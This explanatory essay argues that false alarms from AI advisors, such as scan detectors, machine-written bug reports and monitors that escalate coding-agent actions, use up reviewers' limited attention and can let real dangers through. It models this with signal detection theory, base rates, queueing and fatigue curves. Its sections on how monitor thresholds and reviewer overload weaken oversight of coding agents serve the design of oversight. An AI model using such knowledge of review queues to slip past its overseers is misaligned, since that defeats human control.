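# How Unreliable AI Advice Diverts Human Attention from Real Risks

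## How wrong AI output uses up human attention

In AI safety, attention misallocation means spending people's time or vigilance on wrong AI output when the same effort would have done more for safety elsewhere. It can happen wherever an AI system's output prompts a person to look, decide or act. For example, hospitals use detectors that mark suspicious areas on scans. Language models write reports of supposed software flaws, which people send to the programmers who maintain the software. Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, request permission before deleting a file. Here, "AI advisor" refers to any of these systems, and "reviewer" refers to the person who checks its output.

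This kind of checking is usually called human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who spends a week correctly rejecting hundreds of bad flags may have achieved very little.

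In a hypothetical week, a software company's coding agents take 20,000 actions, 25 of them dangerous. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are real problems, is therefore 1 in 800. A monitoring system flags 500 actions, including 20 of the dangerous ones. The five dangerous actions it doesn't flag are misses, and the 480 harmless actions it does flag are false alarms. A reviewer has 40 hours to check the flags. Each careful check takes 15 minutes, so her attention budget, the amount of careful review she can do in the week, is 160 checks.

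She cannot tell a real danger from a false alarm until she checks the flag. If she checks the flags in the order they arrive, she will probably have reached about six of the 20 flagged dangers by Friday evening. She could instead spend a little under five minutes on every flag, but then she would check none of them properly and may dismiss some real dangers, which also count as misses. If the false alarms fell from 480 to 140 and nothing else changed, she would have only 160 flags to check and could examine all 20 dangers carefully, even though the monitoring system would detect the same number as before.

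Turan (2026) gives a similar example in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, with two guards for one coding agent. Guard A escalates five actions a day to a human reviewer, and Guard B escalates five hundred. Turan questions whether Guard B is safer, as most people would assume, because every escalation uses the same limited attention, and by the three-hundredth harmless request a tired reviewer is clicking "Approve" out of habit. The example assumes this fatigue, which is plausible, and models of a reviewer with limited capacity show what follows from it.

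### From a wrong flag to a missed danger

That false alarms annoy people and waste money is hardly in dispute. The claim that they make people less safe is stronger, and it needs four steps:

1. The AI output is wrong.
2. Finding that out takes a reviewer's time or vigilance.
3. Something else gets less of that time or vigilance.
4. As a result, a real danger goes unnoticed, or someone notices it too late.

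Checking takes time because a wrong flag tends to look like a right one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that because AI generates plausible scientific papers, readers cannot judge reliability from the surface, and each new reader has to reconstruct the argument. Similarly, if four people receive the same bug report, each of them has to check it. The amount of work depends partly on what information comes with the flag. A bare risk score is about the worst case because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the reviewer must either repeat the work of discovery or accept the classifier's authority. Some wrong output takes little time to check because a reviewer can see at a glance that it is wrong.

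Wrong AI output also doesn't reduce safety if attention isn't scarce. A reviewer with 40 hours to check 60 flags loses only time that her employer has already paid for. If she needs more time, the employer can hire a second reviewer, which costs money instead of attention, though that money might have bought some other protection. The lost time must also come from work that protects people, so an hour taken from expense reports doesn't reduce safety.

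The last step is the hardest to establish. It requires that the neglected work contained a real danger and that the reviewer could have caught it in the time she lost. A danger that nobody looked for leaves little evidence, and when an accident does follow, a false alarm earlier in the shift is only one of several possible causes.

Theory, experiments, workplace records, surveys and cost estimates all bear on this argument, but they differ in how many of its four steps they can support. Counting false alarms shows only that the output was wrong. Timing reviewers shows how long checking takes, but not whether other work suffered. Showing that requires knowing what people would otherwise have done, and showing harm requires identifying actual dangers that a less burdened reviewer would have caught. A mathematical model can easily cover all four steps, but only because its author assumes the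 links between them. Evidence for the earlier steps can still be good evidence, as long as nobody presents it as proof of the later ones.

### Displacement, desensitisation and misdirection

The plainest way a false alarm does harm is by taking time from other work. A programmer who spends her evening disproving an invented security flaw does not get to the real one. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free and very widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that each security report occupies three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, and that some of them have perhaps three hours a week for the project. One bad report can therefore use up a colleague's whole week of work on curl. Such reports displace so much because the project puts security issues ahead of every other activity, according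 to a set of slides by Stenberg.

The situation has changed since 2025. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg in May 2026 describing far better reports and more pressure on the team than ever before. Correct reports also take hours to handle, but that work fixes real flaws, so it is generally a heavy workload rather than a misallocation of attention. A team that complains of overload may therefore be receiving good advice.

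Desensitisation carries over from one case to the next, so people who have dealt with false alarms respond less, or more slowly, to later alarms. For example, a nurse who has silenced forty false alarms may be slow to check the next one. In hospitals, this is called alert fatigue. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes busy clinicians who stop responding properly to safety warnings. Most of the warnings need no response, but clinicians then ignore the critical ones as well.

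Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two kinds of alert fatigue, cognitive overload and desensitisation. Cognitive overload is close to displacement, because the clinician has too much to sort through and lacks the time or mental resources to tell relevant warnings from irrelevant ones. Desensitisation is a decline in response with repeated exposure. Both can be present at once, but they call for different remedies. Fewer uninformative alerts and a lighter workload should help with overload, whereas a hospital facing desensitisation might do better to retire old alerts or change how they look.

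They also affect recorded working hours differently. A desensitised reviewer spends less time on false alarms because she dismisses each one in a second or two, so anyone who measured only the hours would conclude that the problem had nearly gone away.

Misdirection happens within a single case, when a wrong AI mark draws attention away from the real problem. For example, a radiologist studies a marked patch of healthy tissue and overlooks the tumour beside it. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, discuss software that draws a box around a suspicious area on a breast X-ray. They argue that the box captures people's attention even when they know they should disregard it, so they may search the rest of the image less thoroughly. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* raises a second possibility, that people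 stop searching too soon after a wrong mark. Both could happen to a radiologist with only one image and plenty of time, so extra staff, the obvious cure for displacement, would do little for misdirection.

### How automation bias differs

A better-known worry about AI advice is automation bias, in which people accept an AI output without checking it enough. The idea is older than current AI and comes largely from aviation and health care. In a classic paper on how people use automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and blamed it for monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues in a discussion of hiring software. The definition covers omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it, and commission errors, in which a person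 follows wrong advice.

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

Automation bias does harm when people believe wrong AI output, whereas attention misallocation does harm through the effort of dealing with that output, whether or not anyone believes it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an imagined night shift on which a dashboard rates a patient "low risk", the nurse moves on, and minutes later the patient's oxygen level plunges. The nurse should have spent time checking the rating. The reviewer with 480 false alarms, by contrast, checks each flag carefully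 and judges every one correctly, but misses dangers because she never reaches them. A perfectly sceptical reviewer would be immune to automation bias but would lose the most time to wrong output, so the standard advice to trust the machine less can make the attention problem worse.

Overload can push people towards unearned trust. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers of scientific papers who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it unchecked, and only verifying draws on their limited attention. When AI makes papers easier to write and their number grows, these readers verify a smaller share and instead ignore some authors and trust others. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also finds complacency where other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) nonetheless lists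 automation bias separately from decision fatigue, in which repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until people approve by reflex. That separation seems right, because a person can approve by reflex without holding any belief about the machine.

Misdirection is the case closest to over-reliance, which is how Kunar and Watson describe the effect of wrong marks. One way to tell the two apart is by what the reader did with the mark. If she accepted it as a tumour, she believed the AI. If she rejected it and still missed the tumour next to it, belief in that mark cannot explain the miss, although she may have trusted the AI where it left no mark.

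### Why the cost is easy to overlook

Accuracy, the usual measure of an AI advisor, counts errors but not the time people spend on them. The monitoring system in the imaginary company was right about 19,515 of 20,000 actions, or 97.6 percent. Checking its false alarms carefully would take the reviewer 120 hours, or three full weeks of work, which the percentage doesn't show. A system that never flagged anything would score even higher, at 99.9 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against using overall accuracy because most actions are harmless and false alarms determine whether the human review queue stays usable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two real systems of almost equal accuracy that needed clearly different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability.

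The other reason is that whoever sends a flag seldom has to check it. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the general problem in a 1971 essay excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention," Simon wrote, and most of the burden falls on the person who receives the information. He used to suggest that friends include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. Language models have widened the gap between the effort of sending a report and the effort of checking it. According to Stenberg's slides, asking a model for a security problem to report takes almost no effort, while volunteers spend hours checking the results.

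Some senders of alerts have a reason to send too many. According to a 2016 commentary cited by AHRQ PSNet, makers of hospital software hesitate to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. A lawsuit over a missing alert is easier to imagine than one over the time a nurse loses to unnecessary alerts.

### When AI advice frees attention

None of this shows that AI advisors use up more attention than they save. Without the monitoring system, the reviewer at the imaginary company would check 160 of the 20,000 actions at random and find a dangerous one about once every five weeks. With the system, she finds about six a week, despite its 480 false alarms. The system is therefore much better than random checks, but worse than a system with fewer false alarms, or than a method that let her catch ten dangers a week in the same 40 hours. Whether an AI advisor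 wastes attention depends on how people would otherwise have used it. Any system that catches rare dangers will also raise some false alarms. Signal detection theory treats the choice of threshold (how strong the signs must be before a system raises a flag) as a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers.

According to Simon, an information system lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". In another passage, quoted in Little's *Information and Attention*, Simon says the crucial question is how much information a system allows people *not* to receive. A doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wished for an alert of this kind: a single notice that all the blood tests are back, which would spare doctors from thinking about them through the day. In Kuhle's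 model, AI can also lead readers to check more than before, if it reduces the effort of verifying faster than the effort of writing.

AI tools meant to save human attention can also use it up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes AI overseers, language models that check other work to relieve human reviewers, and points out that an over-suspicious one sends sound work back to those reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes a way to direct scarce human attention to the cases that need it, but acknowledges that the benefit remains a design claim without data on maintainers' time, depth of review or escaped defects. The AI Frontiers commentary recommends testing people and AI together and reporting separate results for cases where the AI does well and where it fails, because an average can hide rare and severe failures.

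## Signal detection theory and rare dangers

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers mathematically. Engineers developed it for electronic signals, psychologists took it up in the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets wrote the standard text, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. The theory applies to any yes-or-no decision made on uncertain evidence, so the same few quantities can describe an AI advisor, the reviewer who checks its flags, and the two working together.

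### Two curves and a threshold

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the idea with a test for the eye disease glaucoma. High pressure inside the eye suggests glaucoma but doesn't prove it. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor therefore sets a threshold, say 30, and treats any reading at or above it as a sign of disease.

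Besides misses and false alarms, there are two other possible outcomes, hits (diseased eyes above the threshold) and correct rejections (healthy eyes below it). The hit rate, H, is the share of real problems that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. If the doctor lowers the threshold, H and F both rise, and if she raises it, both fall. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms. Only better evidence, which moves the curves apart, can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

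Two formulas separate the quality of the evidence from the choice of threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance between the centres of the two curves, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well a detector can tell real problems from harmless cases. The criterion, c, measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the detector needs strong evidence to raise a flag and negative when it flags readily.

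*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows why one number isn't enough to judge performance. Two people take a test of memory for faces. The first recognises 84 percent of the faces shown earlier and mistakes 16 percent of the new ones for old. For the second, the figures are 98 percent and 50 percent. Their memories are equally good, with a d′ of 2.0, but the second person says "yes" more readily, with a c of −1 instead of 0, and so gets only 74 percent of all answers right, compared with 84 percent for the first. Similarly, a vendor's claim that its detector catches 98 percent of dangers may reflect only a low threshold. The theory also works for AI systems that check other AI systems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the criterion moved while detection of errors stayed almost perfect.

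### Why most flags are wrong when dangers are rare

A reviewer looking at a flag needs to know how likely it is to be real, and neither H nor F tells her. She needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are real problems, which also depends on the base rate, p. Out of all cases, a share pH are real dangers that the AI flags, and a share (1 − p)F are harmless cases that it flags. Therefore:

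PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The number needed to evaluate (NNE), 1 divided by PPV, is how many flags she must check on average to find one real danger.

Suppose an AI advisor screens 10,000 cases, of which 20 are real dangers, with H = 0.90 and F = 0.05. It flags 18 of the 20 dangers and 499 of the 9,980 harmless cases. Only 3.5 percent of its 517 flags mark real dangers, so the NNE is about 29. The advisor is a good detector, with a d′ of about 2.93, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless cases outnumber dangers by about 500 to 1.

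Its owners could raise the threshold until F falls to 0.01. Since z(0.01) is −2.33 and d′ stays at 2.93, z(H) is 0.60 and H is about 0.73. The AI would then flag 14.5 dangers on average, along with 100 false alarms, and the NNE would drop to about 8. The stricter setting misses 3.5 more dangers and avoids 399 useless checks, or about 114 for each extra danger missed. If someone has time to examine all 517 flags properly, the looser setting finds more dangers.

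When a danger is rare, a more lenient threshold can add many false alarms for each extra case it finds. In an example from Swets and colleagues on breast X-rays, a strict threshold finds 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 20 percent of healthy women, while a lenient one finds 95 percent and wrongly flags 50 percent. If half the women screened had cancer, the lenient threshold would add two false alarms for each extra cancer found. If only 5 in every 1,000 have it, the lenient threshold finds less than one extra cancer per 1,000 women and raises almost 300 extra false alarms.

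The best-known application to computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagines a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers perhaps two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten entries. The base rate is then 1 in 50,000. Even a system that flagged every one of those entries would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds low, the system would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

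Axelsson concludes that intrusion detection systems are limited by how well they suppress false alarms, and that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of attacks they expect, not with the much larger number of harmless events. In published tests from the time, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the target. Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers produce more log entries and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

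The arithmetic follows directly from Bayes' theorem, but the inputs are less certain. Axelsson calls the base rates subjective, and the claim that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms rests on studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security. Even with a PPV of only 3.5 percent, a flagged case in the 10,000-case example is about 17 times as likely to be dangerous as a case picked at random. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* accepts the base-rate problem and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond, as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the system useless.

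### How the price of a miss sets the threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. For any piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio is how many times more common that evidence is among real dangers than among harmless cases. Multiplying it by p/(1 − p) gives the odds that the case in question is dangerous. A flag is worth raising when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, this means the AI should flag a case when its likelihood ratio is greater than:

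((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, use the same rule with a value for each of the four outcomes. The "cost of a miss" is then the difference in value between missing a danger and catching it, and the "cost of a false alarm" is the difference in value between flagging a harmless case and leaving it alone. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* used the rule to judge how well animals made choices. It describes the best threshold graphically, as the point where the two curves cross after each is scaled by how common its category is and how much a correct answer earns.

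The best threshold is higher when a danger is rare and lower when missing it does more harm. In a worked example from the National Academies, 10 percent of the people screened have a disease, a false positive shortens life by 0.05 years, and finding a real case adds 0.5 years. The best likelihood-ratio threshold is then 0.90, which is fairly lenient. If the base rate were 0.2 percent, as in the 10,000-case example, and the gains and losses stayed the same, the best threshold would be about 50.

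Designers of safety systems often worry far more about misses than about false alarms, with some reason. The table shows the rule's recommendations for the same AI advisor (d′ of 2.93, 20 dangers in 10,000 cases) as the assumed harm from a miss increases.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | H | F | Dangers flagged, out of 20 | False alarms | NNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 14.5 | 100 | 8 |
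| 290 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18.0 | 499 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 19.1 | 1,100 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 19.9 | 3,300 | 167 |

Under this rule, a designer who thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag a third of all cases. Compared with the 290-to-1 setting, that catches about two more dangers and adds 2,800 false alarms, or roughly 1,500 for each extra danger. If false alarms do no harm, the threshold drops to zero and the best policy is to flag every case, so the flags no longer help anyone decide where to look.

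The calculation is correct for the assumed harms, but the problem is the harm assigned to a false alarm. A designer may count only a moment's annoyance and a click. But if each useless check replaces another check with a 1-in-29 chance of finding a real danger, a false alarm does about 1/29 as much harm as a miss. Treating a miss as 10,000 times worse than a false alarm then overstates the ratio by a factor of more than 300.

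Many organisations have probably never chosen a ratio. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or unwilling to state the balance of benefits and harms behind their thresholds, or don't know that they have struck one. An organisation can find the ratio its threshold implies by running the formula backwards. In the example, accepting H = 0.90 and F = 0.05 means acting as if a miss were about 290 times as bad as a false alarm, and the organisation can then ask whether that seems right.

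People are also not very good at setting thresholds by hand. Botzer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to adjust a fault detector in a simulated factory, after telling them how common faults were and what each outcome would pay. None of the groups found the best settings. Students came closest when they were also told how likely a fault was when the detector gave a warning and when it didn't. Students told H and F, the figures that usually describe a detector, did less well. In an earlier study that Botzer and colleagues describe, participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 percent of the time.

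### The AI and the reviewer in series

An AI advisor and its human reviewer usually work one after the other, so a danger is caught only if the AI flags it and the person then recognises it. If their errors are independent, their hit rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. Their errors are independent if the real dangers the AI flags are just as easy for the person to judge as the ones it misses, and the harmless cases it flags are just as easy to judge as the ones it doesn't.

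Adding a second detector in series can remove false alarms but cannot add hits. Suppose the reviewer has the same rates as the AI, H = 0.90 and F = 0.05. Together, she and the AI have a hit rate of 0.81 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0025. She accepts about 41 of the 517 flags, of which 16 are real, so the share of real dangers rises from 3.5 percent to 39 percent. However, she also dismisses about two real dangers that the AI had found, and she cannot recover the two it did not flag.

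When the AI flags a case, the reviewer should need much less evidence to believe it is dangerous, because the base rate among flagged cases is 3.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent. By the rule above, her threshold should fall by a factor of 18, which is the AI's H divided by its F. Botzer and colleagues report that people do lower their thresholds after a warning, but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research as finding the same "sluggish" adjustment.

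Her threshold can also rise. After hundreds of false alarms, she may demand stronger evidence before believing any flag, which is one way to describe desensitisation. If her d′ stays the same but she moves to H = 0.73 and F = 0.01, she and the AI together catch 13 of the 20 dangers instead of 16. Designers might respond by lowering the AI's threshold to the 1,000-to-1 setting. The AI would then flag 19 dangers, but a reviewer this sceptical would recognise only about 14 of them, still fewer than the original 16. A more sensitive AI can therefore make the pair less safe if it makes the person sceptical enough. Experiments are needed to measure how sceptical people really become.

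Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, reached a similar conclusion about alarms in cockpits, factories and power plants. They treated the alarm and the operator as two detectors with partly correlated errors, and showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the pair. They argued that designers, who usually tuned the alarm alone, could gain a great deal by setting its threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

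Automation bias also shows up as a change in threshold. A person who defers to the AI accepts flags on weak evidence, so she catches more real dangers but also acts on more false alarms. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used d′ and c to measure how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly kept to their own view.

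The assumption of independent errors is convenient but often false. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested it by showing 801 untrained people pairs of photographs that commercial face recognition systems had wrongly scored as similar enough to be the same person. On false matches that would pass only a loose machine threshold, reviewers had a d′ of 1.81 and wrongly accepted under 10 percent. On those that would pass a much stricter threshold, d′ fell to 1.24 and they wrongly accepted about 21 percent. The faces that fooled the systems most were also harder for people. Deference to the machine can't explain the drop, since the reviewers weren't told what the systems had decided.

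Multiplying the AI's error rate by one fixed human error rate would therefore make the stricter system look safer than it is. The stricter system would still be safer overall, because its false matches were about 100 times rarer, while the share that got past reviewers little more than doubled. But the false alarms that remain are harder to judge, and a reviewer may need longer for each one. The study used clear photographs and only a few pairs for each system, so its figures may not apply to police or border work, let alone to other kinds of AI advice.

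### Where the theory fits badly

Standard signal detection theory assumes that every case is either a real danger or harmless (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*). Many flags don't fit either category. For example, a report may describe a genuine programming mistake that no attacker could exploit, and whether it counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on who classifies it. Even when the categories are clear, H is hard to measure outside a test, because it requires a count of the dangers the AI didn't flag, including any that nobody has found.

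The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Axelsson treats ten log entries as one event and acknowledges that a more detailed study would need different units for different attacks. A monitor for coding agents could have a far higher false-alarm rate per working session than per action, even though the reviewer sees the same alarms. The number of false alarms per real danger, or per week, is harder to understate by choosing a convenient unit.

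The formulas for d′ and c also assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Wixted notes that real data often depart from this. The error can be substantial when dangers are rare, because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless curve. If the curve for dangers in the 10,000-case example were one and a half times as wide as the other, a detector that started from H = 0.90 and F = 0.05 would still flag about 16 dangers after its threshold was raised to reach F = 0.01, instead of the 14.5 that the standard formula predicts. The curves may also change over time. Axelsson notes that detection rates fell sharply in one set of tests when the attacks were new, and that skilled intruders will vary their methods to avoid detection.

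A false alarm does more harm when the reviewer's attention is already scarce, but the threshold rule treats the three-hundredth false alarm in a week as no more harmful than the third. Designers also can't simply look up the harm of a false alarm before setting the threshold, because the threshold affects how full the reviewer's queue gets and therefore how much harm each false alarm does.

Human ability isn't fixed either. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) applies the theory to the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people to detect less the longer they keep watch. A reviewer who catches fewer dangers late in her shift may have become worse at telling them apart, which lowers d′, or she may have come to expect fewer of them and raised her threshold, c. A rest might help in the first case and do little in the second. Measuring d′ and c at different times can separate the two. If 500 flags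 lowered the reviewer's d′ from 2.93 to 2 while c stayed the same, she would recognise about 14 of the 18 flagged dangers instead of 16, and would wrongly accept 59 false alarms instead of 25. The theory doesn't predict how workload will change d′ or c, so the size of this drop is an assumption.

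## Models of a reviewer with limited capacity

Signal detection theory puts no limit on how many flags a person can check. In the 10,000-case example, the lenient threshold (F = 0.05) produces 517 flags, of which 18 are real, and the strict threshold (F = 0.01) produces about 114, of which 14.5 are real on average. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours, takes 10 minutes per flag, and recognises every danger she checks. She then has time to check 240 flags.

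With the lenient threshold, which has the higher hit rate, she gets through less than half of the flags. If she takes them in random order, she finds about 8.4 real dangers (240/517 × 18). With the strict threshold, she checks every flag in 19 hours, half the time she spends with the lenient one, and finds 14.5.

| Hours available | Dangers found: lenient, random order | Strict, all flags | Lenient, most suspicious first |
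|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 40 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| 70 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| 86 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

She would need about 70 hours to do as well with the lenient threshold as with the strict one. The last column assumes that the AI scores each flag and that she starts with the highest. She then finds 16.4 dangers in 40 hours, so a low threshold does little harm if the flags are usefully ranked. Ranking also requires flags that can wait for review. A reviewer can sort a week's bug reports on Monday morning, but she can't compare an agent's request at ten o'clock with one that will arrive at four.

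### The shadow price of attention

Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. For a reviewer's time, this is the good that one more minute would do in its best use. She should review an item only if its expected benefit per minute is higher than this shadow price. For example, a flag that has a 1 percent chance of being real and takes two minutes to check should be checked before an equally serious one that has a 2 percent chance and takes ten.

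In the ranked queue, the last flag she reaches in 40 hours has about a 1 in 100 chance of being real, so finding one more danger would take about 17 more hours of checking. If testing the company's backups finds an equally serious problem every ten hours, she should switch to testing backups before the 40 hours are up.

The shadow price also gives the harm of a false alarm, which the threshold rule requires. This is about a hundredth of the harm of a miss with 240 reviews available, and about a fortieth with only 19 hours. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for AI systems that refuse questions they could have answered, leaving them for someone or something else to handle. A fixed limit on such refusals leads to the same choices as a fixed penalty for each one. A cap on what enters human review, which some oversight plans propose, therefore sets an implicit shadow price on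 reviewers' attention.

The average return on a reviewer's attention is a poor guide to the value of additional attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested eight language models that could interrupt a user with questions. When the models could ask without limit, they gained an average of 3.2 points of reward per unit of burden on the user, but the questions beyond those they asked under a budget gained only 1.8. The budget was therefore worthwhile if the user's attention could gain more than 1.8 points per unit elsewhere.

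Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) turn the rule into a score in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They multiply the chance that an AI answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by how much the error matters, then divide by the cost of review. They tested the score on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by the chance of error alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by the full score selected about 144. But the full score ranked easily corrected errors higher, so using it left 72 percent of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88 percent for the chance of error alone.

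Despite that gain, more error remained when errors were weighted by severity. In one reported run, the queue never reached any of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, which are hard to repair. A safety team would want to be careful with a ranking that favors easily repaired errors over serious ones. The test had no human reviewers and used fixed rules to determine which errors counted as repairable.

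### Waiting for a reviewer

Finding a danger on Friday is no use if the harm happened on Tuesday. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates delay to the load ρ, the share of a reviewer's capacity that incoming work takes up. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models an organisation as tasks competing for scarce human attention, gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

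Here S is the average time per check, and c is the standard deviation of check times divided by their average. If c is 1, the middle factor is 1. With checks that average 10 minutes, the average wait is then 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 90 minutes when she is busy 90 percent of the time, and over 16 working hours when she is busy 99 percent of the time. Waits are longer when check times are more uneven. If c is 3, because most checks are trivial and a few take hours, these average waits are five times as long.

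If 10,000 new cases arrive each week, the strict threshold gives the reviewer a load of 48 percent and an average wait of about 9 minutes. The lenient threshold gives her a load of 215 percent, so the backlog of unread flags grows by 277 every week. Even a threshold that produces exactly 240 flags is too low, because her load is then 100 percent and waits grow without limit. Raising the threshold slightly, to produce 216 flags, brings the average wait down to 90 minutes and misses only about one more danger every four weeks. The loss is small because the flags she gives up are the least likely to be real.

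A long wait can defeat the purpose of review. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time available to undo an action. If a bank can recall an agent's payment within an hour and the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, about half of her checks will start too late. The organisation can then hire more reviewers, escalate less, block that kind of action, or refuse it by default. *SARC* therefore treats the escalation rule and the number of staff as a single decision.

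Needless requests also delay other requests. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two coding agents working for the same person. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether a customer can combine two discounts. If the first agent could have found the time zone in old records, its question may delay one that only the person can settle.

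In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent can search for missing information, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, since it loses nothing while it waits, but its question still takes up the person's time. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal, because the cost of a question depends on which others are waiting. They therefore estimate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, which they call the pairwise price of shared attention. In 864 simulated cases, this method came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and never gets tired.

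### Reviewers who tire

Turan drops the assumption that the two-hundredth check is as good as the first. In his model, a reviewer who has already handled ℓ escalations catches a dangerous action with probability:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to her capacity, C. Each escalation beyond that lowers her reliability by the slope, set at 0.02, until it reaches a floor, r_min, set at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches 60 percent of dangers after 45 escalations and 20 percent after 65.

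Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately including many hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the guard escalated every action at or above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through because the guard allowed it or because the tired reviewer approved it.

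| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the guard escalates more, safety first improves and then gets worse, forming an inverted U. This shape follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed and, as he acknowledges, did not measure in people. He also notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the true amount of danger let through would be higher.

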